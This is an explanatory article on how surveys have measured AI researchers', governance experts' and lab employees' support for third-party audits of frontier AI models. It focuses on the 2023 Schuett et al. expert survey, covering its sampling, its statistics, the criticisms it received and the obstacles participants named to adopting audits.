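# Surveys of AI researchers' and lab staff's support for third-party model audits

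## What a model audit is and how surveys measure support for it

A third-party model audit is an assessment of an AI model's safety by people outside the company that built it. Most of the debate concerns the most capable general-purpose models, which come from a few companies, usually called AI labs. Since 2023 several research groups have surveyed AI researchers, governance specialists and lab staff about AI's risks or the precautions labs should take, and some of these groups included third-party audits among the precautions.

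AI researchers and lab staff are worth surveying because they know the systems and because the labs depend on them. In Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute calls for independent safety audits* (2026), Miles Brundage, the former policy chief, described donations to his institute from current and former non-executive employees of leading AI companies. "These are people who know where the bodies are buried," he said. Researchers with rare skills can also choose employers whose values suit them, so management might give staff opinion more weight than public opinion.

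But someone can know how a model works without knowing whether an audit would catch its faults. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) cite work in the sociology of technology which predicts that the people closest to a technology are more uncertain about it than people one step removed. They also advise scepticism towards anyone who assesses a technology while holding a financial or political stake in it. Lab employees have a financial stake because their pay comes from the product.

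### Kinds of outside scrutiny

Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, gave respondents the statement "AGI labs should commission third-party model audits before deploying powerful models." They defined an "AGI lab" as an organisation with the stated goal of building AI that matches or exceeds humans across a wide range of cognitive tasks. They included OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and also counted Microsoft and Meta because those companies do similar research. The statement specifies who commissions the audit and when it happens, but not what the auditor can see, how long the work takes, or whether a bad result would stop the release.

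A year later, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) gave its respondents a fuller description of an audit. The auditor could be a government or an independent body, and would either judge the model's safety or contribute to that judgement. The auditor would also get access to fine-tuning (training the model further) or other suitable technical means. That is much more access than a customer gets. An auditor who can only type questions into a finished product may learn mostly how well the model refuses, and little about what it could do if someone trained the refusals away.

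Several neighbouring practices are easy to confuse with a model audit:

- A third-party governance audit looks at how a company makes and oversees decisions: who can approve a release, for instance, or what reaches the board. No particular model need come into it.
- Pre-deployment evaluation means testing a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before release. The company can do this itself, so support for it is not automatically support for outsiders.
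- Red teaming is a deliberate attempt to make a model fail or cause harm, in order to find its weaknesses. Red teams can be internal too, but Schuett and colleagues asked specifically about external ones.
- In an external assessment of testing procedures, which Uuk and colleagues listed separately, outside firms check how well the company runs its own tests for dangerous capabilities.
- Researcher access lets independent researchers study a model through a programming interface. In the version that Schuett and colleagues used, it covers models the lab has already deployed, and nobody has to deliver a verdict.

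The testing of GPT-4 shows how these categories can overlap. Before releasing the model in 2023, OpenAI commissioned the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, to test it for risky behaviour, including persuasion, long-horizon planning and situational awareness (roughly, a model's grasp of what it is and what circumstances it is in). Although outsiders assessed the model's safety before its release, as they might in an audit, Schuett and colleagues discuss the episode as an evaluation of dangerous capabilities and describe third-party audits as something OpenAI had announced plans for. Schuett and colleagues are specialists who wrote the questionnaire, and some of their respondents probably drew the line between evaluations and audits differently.

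*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the most demanding definition. In a frontier AI audit, auditors verify the developer's safety and security claims, such as a claim about how much computing power went into a training run, and evaluate the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks depend on "deep, secure access to non-public information", which can include model internals, governance records and interviews with staff. The paper uses "assessment" for any work of either sort, rigorous or not, so many assessments are not audits.

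Their audit also covers the whole company. They argue that testing one model in isolation can mislead, because harm can also come from poor information security, bad decision-making, or a model that the company only uses internally. Their audit therefore combines the governance audit and the model audit, which were separate items in the 2023 questionnaire. They set out four levels of assurance. The lowest corresponds to the best current practice, relies heavily on information the company supplies, and mainly covers the properties of a particular system. At the highest level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, which nobody can yet do.

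Testing that falls well short of that ideal can still be useful. Brundage and colleagues report that two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found safety problems in models before release, and that the developers then addressed them. But Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that there was still no standard for a rigorous audit in September 2026. Two people who agree that labs should commission audits may therefore have different things in mind, with one picturing a week of outside testing and the other an ongoing inspection of the entire firm.

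### Four things "support" can mean

The wording of a survey question matters at least as much as the definition of an audit. Depending on the wording, a survey can measure whether respondents agree that audits are good, believe they reduce risk, are willing to accept their burdens, or are ready to help bring them about.

Agreement is the easiest measure of support to collect. Schuett and colleagues wrote statements about what labs should do, and respondents could agree with them without giving anything up. The researchers suspected that this abstract framing increased agreement. They also didn't specify when labs should act, so one respondent could take a statement to mean "now" and another "as we approach AGI".

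To learn what respondents believed about risk, Uuk and colleagues asked whether each measure would effectively reduce four kinds of harm: disruption of critical sectors; damage to democratic processes; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; and harmful bias. Respondents had to assume that the law required the measure, that the company carried it out well and that a competent regulator oversaw it. These assumptions isolate the value of an audit in principle, but they also exclude most of what a sceptic would worry about, such as weak auditors and unenforced rules.

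To find out whether people would accept the drawbacks of audits, a researcher has to state those drawbacks in the question. Audits take money and staff time, can delay a release, and bring outsiders close to trade secrets. Brundage and colleagues expect audits to cost more as the level of assurance rises, and they see a risk that companies that pay for them will lose ground to companies that don't. An engineer could consistently want audits for every lab but oppose one for their own lab alone. To detect this, a researcher might ask, "Would you still want the audit if it delayed your team's release by six weeks?" Neither Schuett and colleagues nor Uuk and colleagues included a drawback of this sort in their audit items.

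Readiness to act is a separate measure, which covers raising the matter with a manager, signing an open letter, turning down a job, or resigning. The donations Brundage described are an example. They are better evidence of commitment than a survey answer, but a few donations are weak evidence of how many colleagues share the donors' view. Readiness to act matters most for assessing pressure on labs, but questionnaires measure it poorly because people can overstate what they would do.

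Support for third-party model audits is narrower than concern about AI safety in general. The survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, first reported in UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), asked who should be responsible for the safe use of AI. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research. A respondent could want far more of that research and still think third-party audits are a waste of time.

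### Reading the numbers

Most of these questions are Likert items, which are statements that people answer on a graded scale. Schuett and colleagues used a five-step scale, scored from -2 for "strongly disagree" to 2 for "strongly agree", with 0 for "neither agree nor disagree". Mean agreement is the average of these scores. It leaves out respondents who chose "I don't know", though the percentages include them.

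An invented example shows how the figures fit together. Suppose someone invites 100 lab employees to react to the statement "Labs should commission outside audits before release", and 40 of them answer:

| Answer | Score | People |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 2 | 24 |
| Somewhat agree | 1 | 10 |
| Neither agree nor disagree | 0 | 3 |
| Somewhat disagree | -1 | 2 |
| Strongly disagree | -2 | 1 |

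The scores add up to 54, so mean agreement is 54 ÷ 40 = 1.35, and 34 of the 40 respondents (85%) agree. Very different sets of answers can have the same mean. It would also be 1.35 if 33 people strongly agreed, one was neutral and six (15%) strongly disagreed.

The response rate, meaning the share of people invited who answered, is 40%. Without further information, we can be certain only that support among all 100 employees lies between 34%, if all 60 people who did not answer disagree, and 94%, if they all agree. In general, with response rate *r* and a share *p* of respondents in favour, the lower bound is *r* × *p* and the upper bound is *r* × *p* + (1 − *r*). The gap between the bounds is the share who did not answer, here 60 percentage points, however respondents answered.

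The true figure is unlikely to be at either extreme, but people who answer a survey may still differ from those who don't. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored an invitation to the survey by Grace and colleagues. Mitchell told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that such surveys may attract people who get less email or are keen to be heard, and so more junior people. To limit the problem, Grace and colleagues kept the invitation vague about the subject and offered $50 or an equivalent donation. They also checked some of their questions for signs of response bias and found none large enough to matter much.

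Response rates also depend on what the researchers count. Grace and colleagues wrote to 20,066 addresses, of which 1,607 failed. Their 2,778 responses are 15% of the working addresses and about 14% of all addresses. O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 people and report a response rate of 7.6%, which matches the 7,595 who started the questionnaire. The 4,260 responses they analysed are 4.3% of the invitations. The calculation is simpler for the two expert surveys. Schuett and colleagues received responses from 51 of 92 people (55%), and Uuk and colleagues from 76 of 303 (25%). The Schuett survey has the fewest respondents but the narrowest worst-case bounds, because its response rate is the highest.

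Those bounds describe only the people on the invitation list, however, and the lists differ in kind. Schuett and colleagues drew up a purposive sample, picking people for their expertise: they chose sectors, then organisations, then individuals, and finally added some unaffiliated experts. They acknowledge that the list probably leaned towards people they already knew. A broad sample starts from a rule that takes no account of anyone's views on risk. Grace and colleagues set out to contact everyone who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022. O'Donovan and colleagues drew names at random from the authors of AI papers on the preprint archive arXiv. (They call their approach purposive too, since no complete list of AI researchers exists and they had to choose a stand-in.)

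### Whose opinion it is

News reports and advocates often speak of what "AI researchers" want, and the phrase runs together three populations.

Published machine-learning researchers are by far the largest group surveyed, and most of them do not work at AI labs. In O'Donovan and colleagues' sample, 77% worked in universities or research organisations, and the authors they invited included scientists who apply AI tools in other fields and social scientists who study the technology. Their "industry" respondents could work at any company.

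AI safety and governance experts are a much smaller group. They have usually thought about audits before being surveyed, so their answers are better informed. Their answers are probably also more favourable, since people seldom specialise in a risk they consider trivial. Uuk and colleagues surveyed a wider range of experts than most, including specialists in elections, infrastructure, weapons and discrimination, but only 7.9% of their respondents came from industry, compared with 17.2% of the people they had targeted.

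Lab employees' opinions could put the most direct pressure on management. These employees include engineers, salespeople and lawyers as well as safety researchers. The 25 lab respondents in Schuett and colleagues' survey were chosen for knowledge relevant to safety and governance, so their answers are a weak guide to what other lab employees think. One person can belong to all three populations, such as a safety researcher at Google DeepMind who publishes at a major conference.

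The main surveys conducted since 2023 differ in these ways. The totals count everyone who took each survey, but fewer people may have answered a given question. Grace and colleagues showed most questions to a random subset of respondents, and Schuett and colleagues let respondents skip 20 of their 50 statements, including the one on governance audits.

| Survey | Year conducted | Population | Respondents | Audit questions |
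|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schuett and colleagues | 2023 | AI safety and governance experts, some of them lab staff | 51 | Yes: model audits and governance audits |
| Grace and colleagues | 2023 | Authors at six leading AI venues | 2,778 | None in the published results |
| Uuk and colleagues | 2024 | Experts in AI safety and in particular areas of risk | 76 | Yes: model audits and outside checks of company testing |
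| O'Donovan and colleagues | 2024 | Authors of AI papers on arXiv | 4,260 | None in the published results |

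## The 2023 expert survey on what AGI labs should do

Schuett and colleagues ran their survey from 26 April to 8 May 2023, about six weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. All seven authors worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, an organisation that studies AI policy. They wanted to find out which safety practices already had broad support among experts and which needed more work.

The paper describes a route from practice to law in which companies try out different safety practices, best practices emerge, standards bodies build on those, and legislators turn the standards into law. The authors aimed the survey mainly at helping best practices emerge, but they also hoped to influence the labs directly. They suggested that labs check the list of practices against what they already did, and they called the findings an encouragement to follow through on announced plans for third-party model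 audits.

### Whom the authors asked

The survey team chose sectors first, then organisations within them, then people within those organisations, and finally added some experts from elsewhere. The sectors were AGI labs, academia, civil society (nonprofits and think tanks), and an "other" category of government, consulting firms and other technology companies. The team judged expertise by a person's role and the number, quality and relevance of their publications.

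They also considered whether someone was likely to be available and willing to take part. This helps explain why 51 of the 92 people they invited responded (55.4%), a high rate for a survey of AI experts. It probably also helped that they sent a reminder, mentioned the survey at a workshop for the same 92 people, and wrote again in the last three days. A high response rate normally suggests that a sample resembles the list it came from, but this list already leaned towards people who were likely to reply.

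About half of the respondents (25) worked at an AGI lab. Thirteen chose academia, and think tanks and nonprofits received 13 choices combined. Nobody chose government. The choices add up to 57, more than the number of respondents, because people could choose several sectors.

Of the 51 respondents, 33 agreed to be named. *New Survey*, a summary for a wider audience by Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, lists them with their affiliations. Eleven gave Google DeepMind as their affiliation and one gave Anthropic. None gave OpenAI, Microsoft or Meta, though some of the lab employees who stayed anonymous may have worked at those companies. The named respondents from outside the labs include Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley; Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford; and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work. All three were well known for their concern about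 AI risk by 2023.

The survey team collected names and answers in separate questionnaires and withheld the demographic data so that nobody could work out who had said what. Lab employees could therefore disagree with their employer or colleagues at little risk. However, outsiders can check the overall totals but can't redo the breakdown by sector.

### What respondents saw

The questionnaire opened with definitions of "AGI", "AGI labs" and "AGI safety and governance practices". Respondents then rated up to 50 statements about what labs should do, 30 of which were compulsory. One of the compulsory statements was that labs should commission third-party model audits before deploying powerful models. At the end, respondents could name practices they thought were missing.

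The authors collected the statements from four places:

- practices that individual labs already followed, such as assessing risks before release;
- practices that individual labs had said they were planning;
- proposals in the research literature, such as third-party governance audits;
- conversations with experts and colleagues.

The paper uses third-party model audits as its example of a planned practice. OpenAI had announced plans to commission them, and the paper reports finding no similar statement from Google DeepMind or Anthropic. Academics had already been discussing such audits for several years.

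The median respondent took 11 minutes. The 51 respondents gave 2,285 ratings, or about 45 each, which leaves at most about 15 seconds per statement. That is long enough for a specialist to report an opinion they already hold, but not to think through who would pay the auditor or what should happen if the auditor found something alarming.

### The results

Of the 51 respondents, 43 strongly agreed with the audit statement, 7 somewhat agreed and 1 somewhat disagreed. That gives 98% agreement and a mean of 1.80 on the scale from -2 to 2. Six other statements also won the agreement of 50 people out of 51:

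| Practice | Strongly agree | Somewhat agree | Neither | Disagree | Don't know | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment before deployment | 47 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.90 |
| Evaluations for dangerous capabilities | 44 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.88 |
| Third-party model audits | 43 | 7 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.80 |
| Safety restrictions on deployed models | 42 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.80 |
| External red teaming | 42 | 8 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.76 |
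| Monitoring of deployed systems | 40 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.75 |
| Internal review before publishing research | 38 | 12 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.69 |

The order within this table means little, because a single respondent changing their mind could reverse several of the places.

The 98% looks less remarkable beside the other results. On average across the 50 statements, 85.2% of respondents agreed, and the mean rating was 1.39. Only 4.5% of all ratings expressed disagreement. The least popular practice, notifying other labs before deploying a powerful model, was the only one without majority support, but more people still agreed (16 of 38) than disagreed (5). Because nearly every practice was popular, the share of respondents who agreed is a poor way to distinguish between those at the top.

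The strength of agreement is a little more informative, because a majority of respondents "strongly" agreed with only 56% of the statements. On audits, 84% strongly agreed, the third-highest share in the survey.

The survey may overstate support because some people tend to agree with whatever statement a questionnaire gives them, and every statement here proposed a precaution. None was worded so that a supporter of precautions would have to disagree. But the respondents did use the rest of the scale when they had doubts. For example, 13 of the 51 answered "I don't know" on enterprise risk management, a company-wide system for handling risk, and the paper concluded that the term should have been explained better. On audits, nobody answered "I don't know" or took the neutral option. The respondents evidently felt they knew what a third-party model audit was, although the questionnaire didn't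 define one.

The survey did not collect respondents' reasons, so it is hard to know what the 50 supporters wanted audits to achieve. Some may have wanted auditors to catch dangerous capabilities, others to reassure the public. The one person who disagreed might have thought audits too intrusive, or too weak to be worthwhile.

The survey team also looked for camps among the respondents, using a statistical method to group people with similar answers. The best result had four groups, but they overlapped heavily. There may have been no real camps, or 51 people may have been too few to reveal them. This analysis was part of a plan the team registered before the survey. They departed from the plan in some places, most notably by dropping a set of regressions because the sample was too small.

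Respondents suggested 50 further practices. Only two came from more than one person: an internal review board and a "merge and assist" clause, which commits a lab to stop competing with, and start helping, a safer rival that is close to building AGI. A few suggestions dealt with how outside scrutiny should work. For example, respondents suggested that labs coordinate on best practices for external auditing and red teaming, and that audits use techniques that protect private data.

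### How far the 98% can be trusted

Even a perfectly random sample of 51 people can differ from the group it came from. A standard way to express this uncertainty is the 95% Wilson interval. For *n* respondents, a share *p* in favour and *z* = 1.96, the two ends of the interval are:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *p* = 50/51 and *n* = 51, the middle of the interval is 94.7% and the margin is 5.0 percentage points, so the interval runs from 89.7% to 99.7%. The middle is lower than 98% because the formula moves extreme results towards 50%, and moves them further when the sample is small. The simpler formula in most introductory textbooks would give 94% to 102%, which is impossible because a share can't exceed 100%.

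The survey team picked 92 people, and 51 of them chose to answer. They weren't a random sample, but the Wilson interval treats them as one drawn from a much larger population of similar experts.

Worst-case bounds don't need the assumption of randomness because they describe only the 92 people invited. Support among them would be 50 out of 92 (54%) if all 41 people who didn't answer disagreed with the audit statement, and 91 out of 92 (99%) if all 41 agreed. A majority of the people invited therefore supported third-party model audits, whatever the others thought. Only 16 of the 50 statements have majority support even in the worst case. No optional statement could, because at most 39 people answered any of those.

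Neither calculation corrects for how the authors chose the 92. Suppose, for illustration, that 400 people were qualified to answer and the authors invited the 92 who were most worried about AI. The Wilson interval would not change, because it depends only on the numbers 50 and 51, and neither would the worst-case bounds, because they treat the 92 as the whole population. But the 50 known supporters would make up only 12.5% of the 400, and the survey would not have included the other 308.

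The paper argues that the real gap is smaller than this, because the field is small and the 92 included many of its leading experts. It acknowledges that deciding who counts as a leading expert was subjective and that the list probably missed some people who belonged on it. The people on the list were also chosen for their track record in areas relevant to AGI safety and governance. Someone who thinks AGI is a distraction from more pressing problems with AI is unlikely to have such a record, however much they know about AI.

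"Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance" recommends that future surveys include junior people and a wider range of fields, such as safety engineering, organisation studies and human-computer interaction. It also suggests including experts from aviation and nuclear power. Those experts could be particularly useful on audits, since both industries have long experience of outside inspection and how it can go wrong.

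The survey shows only that, in spring 2023, most of a selected group of prominent AGI safety and governance specialists agreed that labs should commission outside audits before releasing powerful models. *New Survey* described the result more broadly, as "overwhelming support" among "leading experts", and referred readers to the full paper for the limitations of the sample. Someone who read only this summary could easily take the result for the view of AI experts in general.

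### The Unjournal's criticisms

Two years later the paper received a public review from the Unjournal, an organisation that commissions evaluations of existing research instead of publishing papers. In *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, Pacchiardi and Reinstein (2025) report that both evaluators rated the paper highly and found it valuable for policy. They also disclose a minor conflict of interest in the second evaluation.

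Sampling was one of the first evaluator's main concerns. The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"* (2025) warns that safety-minded respondents may be over-represented. The evaluator thought this especially important because over 40% of the respondents were affiliated with AGI labs. (That figure seems to come from the paper's 43.9%, which is the labs' share of all the sector choices. As a share of people, it is 49%.)

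The worry that the sample is skewed seems right, but the number of lab employees in it is weak evidence. Lab employees could just as well be less keen on outside scrutiny, since their employers would be the ones audited. Lab staff and outsiders also gave almost the same average answer on model audits. Better evidence of a skew is that the authors selected everyone, inside and outside the labs, for knowledge of AGI safety and governance.

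The second evaluator raised a different problem. Some of the statements came from practices that labs already followed or had said they would adopt, and half of the people rating them were lab employees, who would be expected to approve of what labs were doing. The evaluator suggested that the paper should have given a rule for choosing which statements to include.

The 85.2% average agreement depends on which 50 statements the survey included. Respondents suggested others, including a cap on the size of models and a duty to report to an international organisation committed to human rights. If the survey had included 20 proposals as contentious as these, average agreement might have been much lower, even though respondents' opinions of audits would have been the same.

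It matters less for the audit result. OpenAI had announced plans for audits, but Google DeepMind apparently hadn't, and almost all of the lab employees who gave their names worked at Google DeepMind. For them, the statement went further than anything their employer had publicly promised. The other half of the sample didn't work at a lab and was just as favourable. OpenAI's announcement may still have had a subtler effect, since people may see a practice as realistic and find it easier to endorse once a leading lab has announced it.

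The evaluators also questioned one of the paper's conclusions, that labs need to improve their risk management. They pointed out that agreement that labs should do something doesn't show that they are failing to do it. But the conclusion depends as much on the authors' search for public information about what labs did, which found no sign that any lab had a chief risk officer, a risk committee on its board or an internal audit team. That search could have missed arrangements that companies keep private.

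Both evaluators were also wary of the abstract wording, which captures only agreement in principle. The 2023 paper had already acknowledged that this wording probably raised agreement, but called the high level of agreement "a feature, not a bug". The survey was meant to identify practices with broad support, so that others could work out the details later.

That's a fair defence of the survey as a first step, since the paper describes best practice as something that develops in stages. A short statement can show that almost nobody in a group objects to the general idea, which is useful for a standards body to know before it spends a year on drafting. But the 98% figure would be misleading if cited in favour of a particular scheme, with a particular auditor and level of access, because the respondents never saw one.

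### What stood in the way of best practice

On 5 May 2023, while the survey was still open, the authors held a one-hour online workshop for the people they had invited, and 21 attended. The Chatham House Rule applied, so participants could repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. Some attendees may have filled in the questionnaire with the discussion fresh in their minds, but the paper doesn't report how many did.

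Participants were asked what was blocking the creation of best practices. One suggested separating obstacles to determining best practices from obstacles to getting labs to adopt them, and the paper groups the answers this way.

The first group begins with a lack of suitable evaluation criteria, and the paper gives model audits as an example. This is striking beside the 98% result, because an auditor needs something to measure a model against, and participants were saying that nobody had yet agreed on what that should be. Participants also mentioned the lack of agreed definitions, even of "AGI" itself, and the field's rapid change. A practice takes time to test and improve, and the models may be different by then. People also disagreed about how soon AGI would arrive, which affects how urgent these issues are. Many existing initiatives also didn't address AGI labs' specific challenges.

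The obstacles to adoption had more to do with incentives:

- Collective action: a lab might be willing to give up some profit for safety only if its competitors did the same.
- Racing: a lab can tell itself that if it slows down, a less responsible developer will get there first.
- Antitrust law: some practices require labs to cooperate, and competition authorities might object.
- Liability: once a lab has identified and disclosed a risk, someone could use that information against it in court.

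The liability problem is especially awkward for audits because a thorough outside audit produces a written record that a plaintiff's lawyer would want. A lab's engineers could all support audits while its lawyers advised against them, and a survey of safety specialists wouldn't show that conflict.

Participants listed questions for researchers to work on, including two directly about audits: how outsiders can examine a model without the lab giving away sensitive information, and what a robust auditing system would look like, including any lessons from other industries. Other questions were about safety practices more widely, such as how to design a test that could disprove the claim that an AI system is aligned, and where to set the thresholds that trigger stricter rules. The four assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues proposed in 2026 are one attempt to supply the missing details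 on audits.

When asked how to make progress, participants repeatedly raised enforcement. Some proposed that a third party audit whether labs were following the agreed best practices, and thought such an auditor could also voice concerns more freely. This audit would be broader than the one in the questionnaire because it would cover the lab's conduct as well as its model. Others wanted outside pressure on the labs, through binding regulation or greater public awareness. Those participants don't seem to have expected agreement among experts alone to change the labs' behaviour.

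The workshop was a conversation among 21 people, and the paper doesn't report how many supported each point, so the discussion can't show which obstacle was the most serious. But it does make the survey result easier to interpret. Survey respondents overwhelmingly favoured audits, and workshop participants from the same invitation list could also name good reasons why audits might not happen or might not work well.

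### Later surveys

Nobody seems to have repeated the survey since 2023, with the same people or a new sample. GovAI's *Noemi Dreksler*, a profile of the co-author who led the centre's survey work, mentions later projects on public attitudes, on whether AI could have subjective experience and on the views of local US policymakers, but no second round of this survey. So there is no direct evidence of whether specialists still hold the views they reported in 2023, when outside audits of AI models were mostly still at the planning stage.

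The 2024 survey by Uuk and colleagues comes closest, but it asked whether audits would reduce particular risks, not whether labs should commission them. Two newer studies look like possible successors. Both used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing a summary of the group's anonymous answers from each round.

The larger of the two studies, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 272 experts in 37 countries between September and November 2025. It asked them to rate 24 risks from AI and to judge who was responsible for dealing with each. The experts assigned the greatest responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governance bodies such as regulators. The study didn't ask which safety measures would work. It compared the risks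 with and without "pragmatic" efforts to reduce them but left the experts to imagine those efforts, so one expert might have pictured mandatory audits and another better spam filters. The paper lists a separate study of safety measures as future work.

Views of audits were much less favourable in the smaller study, *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026). In January and February 2025, 24 US-based experts in AI technology and policy assessed the desirability and feasibility of 11 categories of legal and policy measures that might give developers an incentive to prevent a catastrophe. Mandatory audits ranked among the least promising, along with mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on who may do what. Voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks ranked higher.

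The two studies had different respondents and different questions, so the 2025 result does not show that support collapsed from 98%. Respondents in 2023 considered whether labs should commission audits, while those in 2025 judged whether a legal requirement was desirable and could realistically happen. The 2025 experts thought comprehensive federal action was unlikely within five to ten years, and they grew more doubtful about the feasibility of most measures as the rounds went on. An expert could easily want every lab to hire outside auditors but expect little from an attempt to force them. Still, the 2025 result is a good reason not to cite the 2023 survey as evidence that experts want audits to be compulsory.

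## How support changes with the kind of scrutiny and its cost

The 2023 questionnaire covered several ways for people outside a lab to find out what it is doing, and respondents supported some of them much less than model audits. The table ranks the main methods by mean agreement, using the figures Schuett and colleagues published for each statement.

| AGI labs should... | Compulsory question? | Agree | Strongly agree | Mean |
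|---|---|---|---|---|
| "commission third-party model audits before deploying powerful models" | Yes | 98% | 84% | 1.80 |
| "commission external red teams before deploying powerful models" | Yes | 98% | 82% | 1.76 |
| "report accidents and near misses to appropriate state actors and other AGI labs" | Yes | 96% | 76% | 1.72 |
| "increase the level of external scrutiny in proportion to" what their models can do | Yes | 94% | 63% | 1.58 |
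| "have bug bounty programs", which reward people for reporting unknown flaws | Yes | 94% | 55% | 1.50 |
| "publish the results or summaries of external scrutiny efforts", with some exceptions | No | 89% | 50% | 1.42 |
| "commission third-party audits of their governance structures" | No | 86% | 46% | 1.34 |
| "give independent researchers API access to deployed models" | Yes | 84% | 41% | 1.22 |
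| "register upcoming training runs above a certain size with an appropriate state actor" | Yes | 78% | 37% | 1.06 |
| "notify appropriate state actors before deploying powerful models" | Yes | 73% | 25% | 0.90 |
| "allow researchers from other labs to scrutinize powerful models before deployment" | No | 59% | 18% | 0.72 |

The order of neighbouring items in the ranking means little. The standard error, a rough measure of how far chance might have moved a mean, is 0.07 for model audits but between 0.13 and 0.19 for the bottom six items. Chance could easily have reversed the order of governance audits and researcher access, but the gap between model audits and scrutiny by rival labs is far too big for that.

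Only 6 of the 39 people who responded to the least popular item disagreed with it, and another 10 were neutral or answered "I don't know". For the item at the top of the table, 1 of 51 disagreed. Strong agreement falls from 84% for the top item to 18% for the least popular one, but mild agreement rises from 14% to 41%.

Three of the items were optional, and 12 to 14 of the 51 respondents skipped each one. These missing answers can't explain the low scores. If all 14 people who skipped the item on governance audits had strongly agreed, its mean would have been 1.53, still well below the mean for model audits. Under the same assumption, the mean for scrutiny by rival labs would have been only 1.07.

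### Why some kinds of scrutiny scored lower

Respondents gave no reasons, so the best anyone can do is check possible explanations against the pattern of scores.

Unfamiliarity probably explains only a small part of why governance audits scored lower, though Schuett and colleagues suggest it as a possible reason. Respondents tended to admit when they didn't understand an item. A quarter of them did so on enterprise risk management, but only 2 of 37 answered "I don't know" on governance audits. Respondents don't seem to have skipped the question, since every optional item got between 36 and 39 answers. Someone who had barely heard of governance audits might still have chosen "somewhat agree" to be safe. But unfamiliarity doesn't explain well why researcher access scored even lower, since the idea is simple and few respondents had trouble rating it.

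Concern about confidentiality doesn't explain the scores well either. Respondents worried mainly about trade secrets should have given the highest scores to the items that expose the least. Access through an API (a programming interface) to a model already on the market reveals little that a paying customer couldn't find out, yet giving researchers this access scored about 0.6 lower than an audit of an unreleased model. The statement about publishing results also scored lower than audits, even though it let labs hold back anything that would "unduly reveal proprietary information". Confidentiality is a more plausible reason to object to scrutiny by rival labs, which would have an obvious use for whatever they saw.

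Distrust of governments and competitors would explain the bottom three rows, but it fits poorly with the score of 1.72 for incident reporting, since those reports would go to state actors and other labs. Respondents also supported an optional statement that labs should share information about security threats with each other (1.49), and nobody disagreed with it. So they didn't object in general to sharing information with governments or competitors. They may have been less keen on giving notice before a release, when a government could intervene or a competitor could bring forward its own launch. However, the incident reporting statement gave an AI incident database as an example, and some respondents may have endorsed the database without thinking much about who would read it.

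For the registration of training runs, Schuett and colleagues speculate that respondents weren't sure which state actor would be appropriate, because the statement deliberately left this open. But the statement about incidents left it open too. Another problem with fear of competitors as an explanation is that lab employees were more supportive than outsiders of scrutiny by other labs, although the groups were too small for this to be strong evidence.

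Control over who inspects explains the pattern somewhat better. A lab that "commissions" an audit or a red team can choose the people and agree the terms. In the bottom three rows, the outsiders are governments or competitors that the lab didn't pick. This explanation also has exceptions. Labs would commission governance audits, yet these scored 1.34, and bug bounties can attract strangers but still had 94% agreement.

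No single explanation fits every row, but the most likely one is that respondents gave their highest scores to work that might catch a dangerous model before release and that the lab could arrange for itself. If so, the 98% agreement with the audit statement partly reflects approval of scrutiny that leaves the lab in charge. A future survey could test this by changing only who appoints the auditor in that statement.

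### What "should commission" leaves open

"Commission" implies that the lab hires the auditor, but doesn't specify whether a regulator must approve the choice, whether the lab or an industry fund pays, or whether the lab can drop an auditor after an unwelcome report. These details matter because an auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. One respondent might have pictured a firm from an official list, and another a consultancy that the lab had used for years.

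The auditor's access could range from an afternoon of typing prompts to a month with the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine its behaviour.

It is also unclear when the duty begins. Schuett and colleagues set no threshold for "powerful", and a lab could use a new model internally for months without "deploying" it, if the word is read narrowly. Responses to two of their other statements suggest that a broader duty would have been less popular. The optional statement that labs should treat internal deployments like external ones scored 0.97. The statement that they should treat significant updates like new models scored 1.14, and 7 of 51 people disagreed with it. Both statements concern the lab's own risk assessments, not outside audits. But auditing internal use and every major update would be much more work than one audit per launch, and some of the 50 supporters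 might have opposed requiring it.

A lab could do what the statement recommends and still release a model after an auditor reports that it gives users real help in making a nerve agent. Most respondents presumably wouldn't approve, since 47 of the 51 agreed with a separate statement that labs should pause development "if sufficiently dangerous capabilities are detected". But that statement gives auditors no power. A respondent could agree with both statements and still want the lab's own executives to decide what counts as sufficiently dangerous.

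A requirement to *pass* an audit would therefore go much further than a recommendation to commission one. It would need a standard for the model to meet, someone with the authority to judge whether it had, a penalty for releasing it regardless, and a law or binding contract. People who say labs "should" commission audits are only expressing a view about good conduct, and may not want to penalize labs that don't.

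Schuett and colleagues used the softer phrase "should strongly consider" in one item, on releasing powerful models only through an API. They suspected that agreement might have been even lower with stronger wording.

### The missing cost

One of the Unjournal's evaluators asked whether people who endorsed outside red teams and audits would still endorse them if they caused long release delays. No published survey of AI researchers or lab staff seems to include this question or one about a similar drawback of audits.

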